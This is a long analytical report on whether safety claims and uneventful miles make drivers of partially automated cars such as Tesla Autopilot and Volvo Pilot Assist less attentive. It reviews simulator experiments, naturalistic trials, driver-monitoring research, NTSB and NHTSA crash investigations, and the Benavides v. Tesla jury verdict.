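Accounts conflict about which group took over more in two other situations, where taking over was optional. According to Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research*, an article from another simulator company, the trust-lowered group took control 2.5 times as often. Singer and Jenness likewise describe the trust-promoted drivers as less likely to intervene. The abstract of *Introduction Matters* reports the opposite, that the trust-promoted group's odds of overruling the system were 3.65 to 5 times higher. That would fit poorly with the other results, so the abstract may contain a mistake.

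The practice drives make the collisions hard to interpret. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022), in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, point out that the trust-lowered group had practised a critical takeover much like the one it later faced. Those drivers may have avoided the obstacle because of that practice, regardless of what they believed about the system. The experiment also had no group with a neutral introduction, so the difference between the groups may have arisen more because the warning helped than because the reassuring message did harm.

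Souders and colleagues ran a larger simulator experiment, in which all 134 participants practised the same uncritical takeover. They all watched a video that explained the levels of automation and the limits of the Level 3 system they were about to use. For half of them, the video ended with a reminder to watch for hazards and be ready to take over. For the other half, it ended with a list of benefits that future Level 4 or 5 cars might bring, including greater safety from removing human error. Neither the participants nor the experimenter who dealt with them knew which ending they had been assigned.

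The ending made no significant difference to how much people watched the road or how well they took over. There were three collisions, two in the group that received the reminder. The group that heard about future benefits reported feeling more familiar with such systems, though still not very familiar. Both groups watched the road less on later drives.

The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the effect of the ending on takeover time ran from 0.38 seconds faster to 0.11 seconds slower for the group that heard about benefits, so a delay like the one Körber and colleagues measured is very unlikely. The results for attention are less conclusive. They are compatible with the benefits group having spent anywhere from 36% less to 15% more of its time looking at the road.

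Souders and colleagues acknowledge that the two endings differed only subtly. They had also taught everyone about the driver's role and said that pay would depend partly on safe driving, which could have kept the benefits group alert. The two experiments suggest that a few optimistic sentences have little effect on drivers who understand their role and have a reason to be careful. A whole introduction designed to reassure may have much more effect, especially on drivers who have never practised an emergency.

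### Autonowashing

In 2020 the researcher Liza Dixon coined the term "autonowashing" for a common fault in how companies and journalists describe these systems. She modelled it on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Souders and colleagues define autonowashing as misrepresenting how much human supervision a partly automated system needs. They argue that it worsens drivers' ignorance about how to use the technology.

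The definition fits the "10x safer" remark by Tesla's chief financial officer, which left out the supervising driver. Tesla's product page falls outside the definition, even if the page's statistics are weak, because it calls the system "Supervised" and warns against complacency.

Under a strict reading, the AutonoDrive materials were not autonowashing, because they stated the driver's duty correctly. Yet they left people with false beliefs about what the car would do. A regulator who checked only whether an advertisement mentioned supervision would have approved them. Singer and Jenness conclude that consumer information should be balanced as well as accurate, with enough emphasis on a system's limits. Balance is harder to enforce than accuracy because it depends on things like a narrator's tone of voice.

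### Whether crash statistics persuade drivers

A crash statistic may be less persuasive than a name, partly because it can lead drivers to compare the system with themselves. Most drivers think they are safer than average. Nees argued in 2019 that a self-driving car described as "safer than the average driver" may therefore not be as safe as most people want. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan made a similar argument in 2021, adding that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms.

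If a driver believes that she has 30% fewer crashes than average, a system with 20% fewer crashes than average would seem less safe to her than her own driving, and she would have no reason to relax. But this argument is strongest for modest claims. To be equally unimpressed by Tesla's claim of seven times fewer collisions, she would have to believe that she crashes less than a seventh as often as the average driver. Few people are likely to be that confident, although many might not believe the figure. In a 2020 AAA survey cited by Singer and Jenness, only 12% of Americans said they would trust a car to drive itself with them inside.

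Public scepticism is also little guide to the attitudes of the people most at risk of complacency, because someone who distrusts automated driving is unlikely to pay for it. Owners who use FSD every day have chosen to do so and may be more receptive to favourable statistics than the public is. Some people who do not believe that a system drives better than they do may still think it good enough to let them answer a text message.

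Descriptions can make people more accepting of automated cars. In a 2016 experiment by Nees, summarised by Souders and colleagues, people read short descriptions of a self-driving car online. Those who read about perfect automation were more accepting than those who read about a car that the driver had to monitor and sometimes correct. However, Nees measured attitudes, and the readers never had to supervise a car.

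Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, came closer to testing numbers by telling people how reliable a simulated system was. Before each of 16 short drives, 30 participants read a sentence about the system's chance of success or failure, such as an "absolutely high chance" of success. The car then advised them whether to brake or go straight at a foggy intersection. The advice was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Describing the same reliability as a high chance of success rather than a low chance of failure made no significant difference to trust or self-rated awareness.

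The system's reliability did matter. On a five-point scale, people with the perfect system rated their trust in it at 4.05 on average, compared with 3.09 for people with the worst one. They scored lower on awareness of the situation, at 2.74 compared with 3.26. One participant in the perfect group said that in the last few drives she had almost stopped looking at the surroundings and simply followed the advice.

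Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of describing a system as reliable from the effect of its performance, because the people who read the most favourable sentences also had the system that never made a mistake. Their awareness score also combined questions about attention with questions about how complex and changeable the situation was, so an unreliable system could raise the score by making the drive more confusing. The results therefore don't establish that telling people a system is reliable makes them less attentive.

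None of these researchers showed drivers a crash statistic and then measured how closely they watched the road, which is the main gap in the case that safety claims cause complacency. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that favourable introductions can raise expectations and reliance, but the evidence about attention is mixed. A figure such as "seven times fewer collisions" might have the same effect as the AutonoDrive materials, a weaker effect because drivers doubt it, or a stronger one because it sounds like proof.

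An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give two groups the same car, product name and training, but tell only one group about the crash statistic. They would track the drivers' eyes and then, in a simulator, have the system fail without an alert. A third group could hear the statistic along with an explanation that it partly reflects supervising drivers preventing crashes, to test whether this keeps people watching. If 30% of one group crashed and 10% of another, about 62 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two groups of that size would total fewer people than Souders and colleagues recruited.

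## How trust and uneventful miles reduce a driver's attention

Drivers form much of their trust in a system by using it. Each mile without trouble gives them some reason to expect another, and they may gradually watch less closely. Psychologists studied this effect in cockpits and control rooms long before carmakers sold cars that steer themselves, and researchers have since looked for it on ordinary roads. The road trials are small, and most measure what drivers do with their hands and eyes, which is easier to record than whether they would catch a serious mistake.

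### Missing the failures of a steady system

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at noticing when automation fails. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they kept a moving target centred by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated routine that detected system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which they had to catch themselves.

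For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. On average they caught about 33% of them, compared with 82% for people whose routine kept changing.

Some of the steady routines performed poorly and others performed well, so the experiment shows that people stop checking automation when its performance doesn't vary, whether or not it is good. The effect also depended on having other tasks. When people only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. A driver supervising automation has no other official task either, but usually has a phone within reach.

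According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of later research, both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not prevent it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained why such lapses were likely. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machinery and take over when it failed, a job people do badly. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display that hardly changes. She added that people will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

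Taking over is also hard, because manual skills fade without use and the person needs them just when something has gone wrong and the situation is unusual. A driver whose car swerves has a second or two to work out what is happening, while operators of manually controlled plants, Bainbridge noted, might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

A driver has more to look at than an operator watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But nearly everything the driver sees is normal traffic that the system is handling, and signs of failure are rare. In a simulated partially automated car, people watching for hazards got worse at detecting them over a 40-minute drive and found the work demanding and stressful.

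Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, add that systems mostly work because people improvise in situations the designers didn't foresee. If so, the driver is there partly to handle such situations, which no training course can list.

### How a better system can produce more crashes

If a driver's attention depends on experience, improving a system can have a perverse result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes an error every 1,000 miles that would cause a crash if nobody corrected it, and that the driver catches 99.9% of these errors. In a million miles, the system makes 1,000 errors and the driver misses one, which causes a crash.

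The company then improves the software so that it errs only once every 10,000 miles. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year with the system used to correct it about once a month and now does so about once a year. The driver relaxes and catches 98% of errors. Over a million miles, the software now makes 100 errors, a tenth as many as before, but the driver misses two of them. Both lead to crashes, which doubles the crash rate.

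In supervised driving, the crash rate is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the driver misses. A system that makes fewer errors therefore produces more crashes whenever the share of missed errors grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here errors became 10 times rarer, but the share the driver missed rose 20 times, from 0.1% to 2%, so the crash rate doubled. If the driver had caught 99% of errors, the crash rate would have stayed the same.

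The effect has a limit, because a driver can miss at most all of the errors. The table adds two further improvements to the example, again using invented numbers.

| System errs once every | Driver catches | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10,000 miles | 98% | 2 |
| 100,000 miles | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000,000 miles | 0% | 1 |

By the last row, the driver contributes nothing and the crash rate has returned to its starting level. The worst results come in between, when the system is good enough to make the driver complacent but not good enough to drive alone. Bainbridge similarly wrote that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training the people who supervise them.

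Nobody has measured the share of dangerous errors that ordinary drivers catch, so no real product can be placed in the table. If collision rates with FSD have fallen, as Tesla told European regulators, better software has so far prevented more collisions, at least on average, than any loss of attention among Tesla's customers has caused. The example shows only that a net improvement is not guaranteed.

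### Drivers over weeks of use

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger trial, in which 29 people from the Boston area drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Analysts coded video of highway driving second by second, recording when drivers did something that occupied their eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating, grooming or pressing buttons on the console.

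Volvo updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C afterwards. The table shows the percentage of highway time that drivers spent on these distracting activities.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
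| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were still wary of it. In the second two weeks, their distraction with Pilot Assist was more than three times as high, as one would expect if uneventful miles reduce attention.

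These numbers are uncertain, however, because group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, and group A for about an hour. A few long meals or phone sessions could have produced much of the increase. Only group B's overall increase was statistically significant, although group A did become significantly more likely to eat, groom or reach for things and to take both hands off the wheel.

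IIHS publicised early results for group A in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) and later corrected them because of video-coding errors. According to the corrected notice, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. In the 2024 paper, however, the ratio of about 17 is a comparison with manual driving, and the odds of hands-off driving were about 9.6 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first. Both estimates are very imprecise. Hands-off driving was still uncommon, at 6.2% of group A's time with the system.

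Group C's drivers were already distracted about a third of the time at the start, so their distraction did not increase over the month. Unlike for groups A and B, the researchers had recruited people who drove a lot on highways, and Volvo had improved the steering by then. In training, groups A and B heard mostly about where the system works and where it does not, whereas group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Singer and Jenness found that a demonstration drive made people slower to take the wheel, so group C's training may have mattered, but Reagan and colleagues could not separate its effect from those of the other differences.

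The trial could not show whether distracted drivers would have missed a failure. Evidence on that comes from simulators. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which the automated steering failed without an alert. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often.

### What regular users say

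Volunteers in a borrowed car might behave differently from owners. IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, none of which is self-driving, and published the results in 2022 as *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

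The gap between 53% and 12% might come from the products, their names or their buyers. IIHS noted that the name ProPILOT Assist suggests that the system helps a driver. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and most owners of Super Cruise and Autopilot were men, while ProPILOT Assist owners were more evenly mixed. The survey recorded what people said they were comfortable doing, so some may watch the road more than their answers imply.

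In a study published in 2023, Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and the test version of FSD. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises the study and reports that many of these users trusted the system more or less than they should have. Some knowingly broke the rules and found it easy to defeat the check for hands on the wheel. Others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or did not understand its limits. Interviews cannot show how common either group is, but the distinction matters for safety claims because better information might help the second group and would probably do little for the first.

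Mukherjee and colleagues also describe interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 professional safety drivers, who supervise automated cars. These drivers had learned to distrust particular manoeuvres and often braked, steered or took over early. Regularly seeing the software fail seems to have kept them alert.

### Evidence that drivers stay watchful

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They fitted cameras to Tesla owners' cars and examined thousands of times the driver switched Autopilot off, including many when the system was having difficulty. The owners used Autopilot for about a third of their miles, and the researchers found no sign that trusting it had made them significantly worse at supervising it.

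This is evidence against the idea that people inevitably stop watching. It is also consistent with the example of the improving system, because Autopilot got into difficulty about every ten miles in this study, which gave drivers frequent reminders to watch it. The same people might behave differently with software that went thousands of miles between errors.

The study was also limited by its sample of about 20 owners, all early enthusiasts who had agreed to be filmed. That is too few to reveal lapses that occur once in many thousands of miles. The researchers judged vigilance by how drivers responded when trouble arose, so a driver who often looked away at quiet moments could still have been judged vigilant. Reagan and colleagues cite several other road studies in which people using partial automation spent more time looking down or inside the car. Both findings can be true if drivers look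 away only when the driving looks easy, but this strategy fails if the system makes a mistake at such a moment.

### How much watching is enough

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to judging people by the failures they miss. Someone with several things to watch should look least often at whatever is least likely to go wrong, and even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will sometimes miss a failure that happens between looks. An investigator must therefore establish how often a person ought to have looked before calling them complacent. Moray and Inagaki thought the label tended to blame operators unfairly, and argued that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

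Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson applied this idea to earlier experimental data in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). They calculated the best way to divide attention between the tasks in a flight simulation and how much worse other ways would be. People with constant, highly reliable automation departed further from the ideal than others did. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson argue that growing complacency would have made it less efficient.

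A rough standard for driving follows from the earlier formula. If supervised driving is to be at least as safe as ordinary driving, then:

largest share of errors the driver may miss = human crash rate ÷ system's error rate

Suppose people crash once every 500,000 miles without the system. If the system errs every 1,000 miles, the driver can miss at most 0.2% of its errors to match that rate. If it errs every 10,000 miles, the driver can miss 2%. If it errs once every 500,000 miles, it matches that rate without supervision. Moray and Inagaki are therefore right that a better system calls for less watching, and a driver who eases off as the software improves isn't necessarily complacent.

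Even so, a driver cannot check the road only occasionally, as an operator might check a gauge. A slow industrial fault may leave minutes to respond, but at 65 mph a car travels about 480 feet during a five-second look at a phone, and a hazard can appear and the car can hit it within that distance. The driver may be able to miss a small share of errors, but keeping that share small still requires watching the road nearly all the time.

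The driver also needs to know how often the system errs when nobody corrects it, and companies that sell driver assistance do not advertise this rate. Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million supervised miles. A driver who mistook that figure for the software's own error rate and applied the standard would reason soundly to the dangerous conclusion that FSD needs no watching. This may be the most direct way for a safety claim to cause complacency, and it can happen to a driver who is neither lazy nor careless.

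### Whether the word explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, question whether complacency is a scientific concept at all. They call it a folk model, meaning an everyday idea that researchers have adopted without making it precise. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into things researchers can measure. They also argue that it is hard to disprove and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

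After a crash, an investigator may reason circularly by saying that the driver missed a stopped truck because of complacency, then citing the missed truck as proof that the driver was complacent. This reasoning doesn't explain why the driver looked away or what would have prevented it.

Defining complacency by how much a person watches avoids some of these problems. The Volvo trial recorded what drivers did with their hands, phones and food, and those results are useful whether or not anyone calls the behavior complacency. This is close to Dekker and Hollnagel's proposal to study performance and put less weight on uncertain states of mind. The idea that uneventful experience reduces attention is also falsifiable, because it predicts that drivers will watch less as the trouble-free miles add up. Groups A and B in the Volvo trial fitted this prediction, but group C did not, unless its drivers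 had relaxed before the filming began.

The objection is stronger when someone uses the word "complacency" to explain a driver's motives. Aerossurance describes a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to replace the word with two questions, whether the person saw the risk and whether they accepted it. The Tesla users in Nordhoff's interviews included some who did not see the risk and some who saw it and accepted it. Dekker and Hollnagel's warning about overgeneralising also applies to complacency among regulators and companies, since experiments with gauges and steering wheels are not evidence about how institutions behave.

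### Driver monitoring

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. Older systems use a torque sensor in the steering to measure the small force that a hand puts on the wheel. The sensor cannot detect whether the driver is looking at the road, and it may not register a hand that rests lightly. Newer systems point a camera at the driver, usually with infrared light so that it works in the dark. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and starts a timer when the driver looks away for too long.

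If the driver does not respond, the alerts escalate. The 2020 Tesla Model 3, which at the time used only the torque sensor with Autopilot, first displayed a message and a flashing blue light to prompt the driver to turn the wheel slightly. It then gave more urgent visual and audible warnings. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

In a second trial, IIHS and MIT tested how 14 drivers who had never used partial automation adapted to these alerts. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot in a month and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. During about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

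Drivers typically responded to warnings within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver. Between the first week and the fourth, escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, so the drivers had learned to respond, but first warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26%. Around the time of the warnings, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel sooner after a warning stopped.

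In effect, some drivers learned to trigger the sensor by nudging the steering wheel. Bainbridge described the same weakness in an older method of keeping operators attentive, which was to make them log readings. She observed that people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are, and a nudge of the wheel is even weaker evidence of what a driver has seen.

It is harder to say whether the alerts made the drivers safer. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, so interrupting a long look at a phone may help even if the driver soon returns to it. The trial had no comparison group without alerts, and its sample of 14 was too small to study crashes. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), who published the trial as *Finding windows of opportunity*, think much of what they saw would apply to other makes, because many systems use similar safeguards. The Volvo trial partly supports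 this view. Volvo's second update added warnings that turned from amber to red and repeating tones that became pulsing ones, yet group C, which drove after that update, was the most distracted of the three groups.

Cameras should be a stricter check than torque sensors, because they require the driver to face the road. These trials have not shown how much more attentive cameras make drivers, and a camera cannot detect a driver who is looking ahead but thinking about something else. Super Cruise has used a camera to monitor drivers since its launch, and its users were the most likely in the IIHS survey to feel comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

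Wang and colleagues instead tested ways to help the driver see that the system had missed something. They put 48 drivers in a simulator with a display projected onto the road ahead. Depending on the group, the display drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, showed the car's planned path, did both or showed nothing. Each driver then faced six failures without an alert, such as the system missing a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. With the boxes, the only clue on the display was that the pedestrian had no box.

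The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and better awareness appeared to explain why the displays helped people take over. The planned path increased trust more than the boxes did. However, six failures in one session would keep drivers alert. Bainbridge doubted such displays in 1983 because an operator will not watch a screen if the automation behind it rarely fails. An owner who has seen correct boxes around every pedestrian for a year may have stopped checking for missing ones.

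Carmakers have taken different approaches to monitoring drivers. In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and gave 11 of them, including Tesla's, its lowest mark. By then Tesla had recalled more than two million cars to add warnings to Autopilot. These changes are least likely to reach the drivers who need them, because drivers had to opt in to some of them and could reverse them, as NHTSA later found and CarExpert reported in *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*.

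Later in 2024 Tesla began to rely mainly on the cabin camera while FSD is on. It monitored drivers' eyes more strictly and stopped regularly asking those who were watching the road to turn the wheel. This probably improved attention, given how easily people in the trial learned to nudge the wheel, although a driver whose hands are in their lap needs longer to steer away from a hazard. Musk's plan to let people text while FSD drives would weaken the eye monitoring, because the camera would have to allow the long looks away from the road that it is meant to prevent.

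## Crashes and court cases where safety claims were blamed

Investigators and one jury have blamed fatal crashes partly on drivers who relied too much on Autopilot. To attribute such a crash to a safety claim, they would have to show that the driver heard the claim, believed it, watched the road less because of it, and would otherwise have avoided the crash. Crash records usually provide good evidence of what the driver and the car did in the last minute, but much less evidence of why the driver was not watching.

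### Mountain View

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States and makes recommendations, but it cannot regulate. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the death of Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, on his way to work in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018. Autopilot was following another car at about 64 mph when it steered his Tesla Model X left, out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. With no car ahead, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph. About six seconds after it began to steer left, it hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The car had not braked or warned him.

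A strategy game was active on Huang's phone, and the steering wheel sensor detected no hands in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the game had probably distracted him, that he relied too much on Autopilot, and that Tesla's weak monitoring had made it easier for him to become complacent. On that kind of road, Autopilot let a driver go three minutes without touching the wheel before the first warning. In the last 15 minutes of the drive, Huang took his hands off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds each and received no alert.

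Tesla had given him correct information about his role. His wife remembered him learning that he had to keep his hands on the wheel. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and drivers had to accept a notice that Autosteer "does not make your vehicle autonomous" before using it. He also watched YouTube videos about Autopilot in his spare time, which may have given him a different impression of that role.

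Huang knew about the fault that killed him. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's data include two earlier occasions when Autopilot apparently steered towards the same spot and Huang, with his hands on the wheel, corrected it within two seconds. So it is hard to argue that a safety claim had hidden the system's weakness from him. He may have come to think the error was manageable because he had caught it before.

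The Nation (Thailand)'s *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* quotes Tesla's response that the crash could only have happened if Huang "was not paying attention to the road". That is probably true, but it does not explain his inattention. A damaged barrier, unrelated to Autopilot or his phone, also contributed to his death. Another car had crushed its shock-absorbing cushion 11 days earlier, and California had not replaced it. The NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

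### Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach

The NTSB compared Huang's crash with three others. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, and in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a truck crossed the road in front of a Tesla on Autopilot. Neither the cars nor their drivers reacted, and both Tesla drivers died. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla hit a parked fire truck after the car it was following changed lanes. The Tesla driver reported no injuries.

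Both Florida roads had cross traffic. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for such roads, but the software let drivers use it there. After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict their systems to suitable conditions and to monitor drivers more effectively. Five described what they were doing about the first request. Tesla did not formally reply, and later told investigators that such restrictions did not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where to use it.

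The NTSB also asked Tesla for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, and the company's lawyers answered that it had no data analysis on users' habits. Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for Autopilot during that investigation, so it was promoting the system's safety record without having analysed how closely drivers supervised it.

In all four crashes, the NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance, and a design that let the driver stop supervising. None of its statements of probable cause mentions Tesla's advertising, its crash statistics or the name Autopilot. A driver's failure to react is weak evidence of overreliance by itself, because distracted drivers in ordinary cars also fail to react. In Huang's case, the phone records and the long periods with no hands on the wheel make the finding more convincing.

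### The Uber test car in Tempe

Five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the Volvo with an experimental self-driving system and put an operator at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone during the trip. The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the main factor and Uber's inadequate measures against complacency as a contributing one.

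This operator's job was to watch the road, and she had not bought the car on the strength of safety claims. Her case shows that people can stop supervising an automated car without any consumer marketing. Long periods of uneventful driving, which reduce attention in experiments, may be enough. Marketing could still make the problem worse among customers, and an employee may share her employer's confidence in its product. But investigators cannot assume that Tesla misled an owner just because the owner was inattentive.

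### NHTSA's Autopilot investigations

NHTSA opened its first investigation of Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend, though it noted that this was not a finding that no defect existed. The investigation produced the disputed figure of a 40% fall in crashes after Teslas received Autosteer. The NTSB later criticised NHTSA for failing to examine how often drivers misused Autopilot and whether its alerts kept them attentive. NHTSA had examined Autopilot less closely than the risk warranted, but there is no evidence that Tesla's safety claims were the reason.

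A second, larger investigation began in 2021, and its results appear in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
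- In 145, the Tesla left a slippery road, such as a wet one.
- In 111, the Tesla left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer.

Fourteen people died and 54 were injured in these crashes. According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 crashes had at least five seconds to respond but neither braked nor steered to avoid the hazard.

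NHTSA concluded that Autopilot inspired confidence because it controlled so much of the driving and was easy to switch on, but that its checks on the driver were weak. The agency said a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. It also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control, and said other carmakers generally use more cautious words such as "assist".

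Misleading claims could lead drivers to expect too much of Autopilot, but NHTSA attributed drivers' expectations to how the system behaved and what Tesla named it, not to crash statistics. NHTSA also examined only crashes, so its sample could not show how attentive Autopilot users are in general. That would require a comparison with similar drivers on similar roads without Autopilot. Of the 467 crashes, 256 involved slippery roads or accidental disengagement. Overconfidence may have mattered less in those, although NHTSA saw signs that drivers expected too much of the system there too.

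Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. The agency told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes in cars that had already received the fix.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The most public test of Autopilot's marketing was a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S on an unlit two-lane road with Autopilot on. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but he was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, pushing it into two people. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

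The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it did not warn McGee about any of them or engage its emergency brakes.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and could cite many claims by the company and its chief executive, Musk. A caption in a Tesla commercial said the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Musk said in October 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. Shortly before the crash, he suggested that Autopilot would need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months. He also reasoned that greater safety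 would justify less supervision, asking how much safer than a person Autopilot had to be before drivers could stop monitoring it, and arguing that monitoring "does not help much" once a system is dramatically more reliable than a human.

The court found no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks about the car, and he did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy it. He had probably watched other videos, online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

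McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely and that the car would not stop at stop signs. But he also testified that he had expected it to avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. The AutonoDrive group in Singer and Jenness's experiment showed a similar combination.

Tesla's alerts, by contrast, had certainly reached him. In three months, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which disable Autopilot after a driver ignores too many alerts. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had already received one strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded this pattern but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

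Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, argued that McGee had become complacent and confused about what Autopilot could do. But she acknowledged that she had no study or data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users, and that it would be speculative to say McGee would have stayed off his phone without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' other main expert, Alan Moore, conceded that drivers not using Autopilot had also run the stop sign and crashed at that junction. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. If the same share held across a large fleet, many drivers would have this misconception.

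### What the jury decided

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its 33% share, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million = about $243 million

The plaintiffs had originally also accused Tesla of misrepresentation, but that claim did not reach the jury. The jurors considered whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The plaintiffs alleged that the design was defective because Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers poorly, and did not brake for the parked car.

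One of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury hear Musk's general statements about Autopilot as evidence of those expectations. Under this test, the jury could find Tesla liable without finding that a safety claim had made McGee inattentive, even if he had never heard any of Tesla's marketing.

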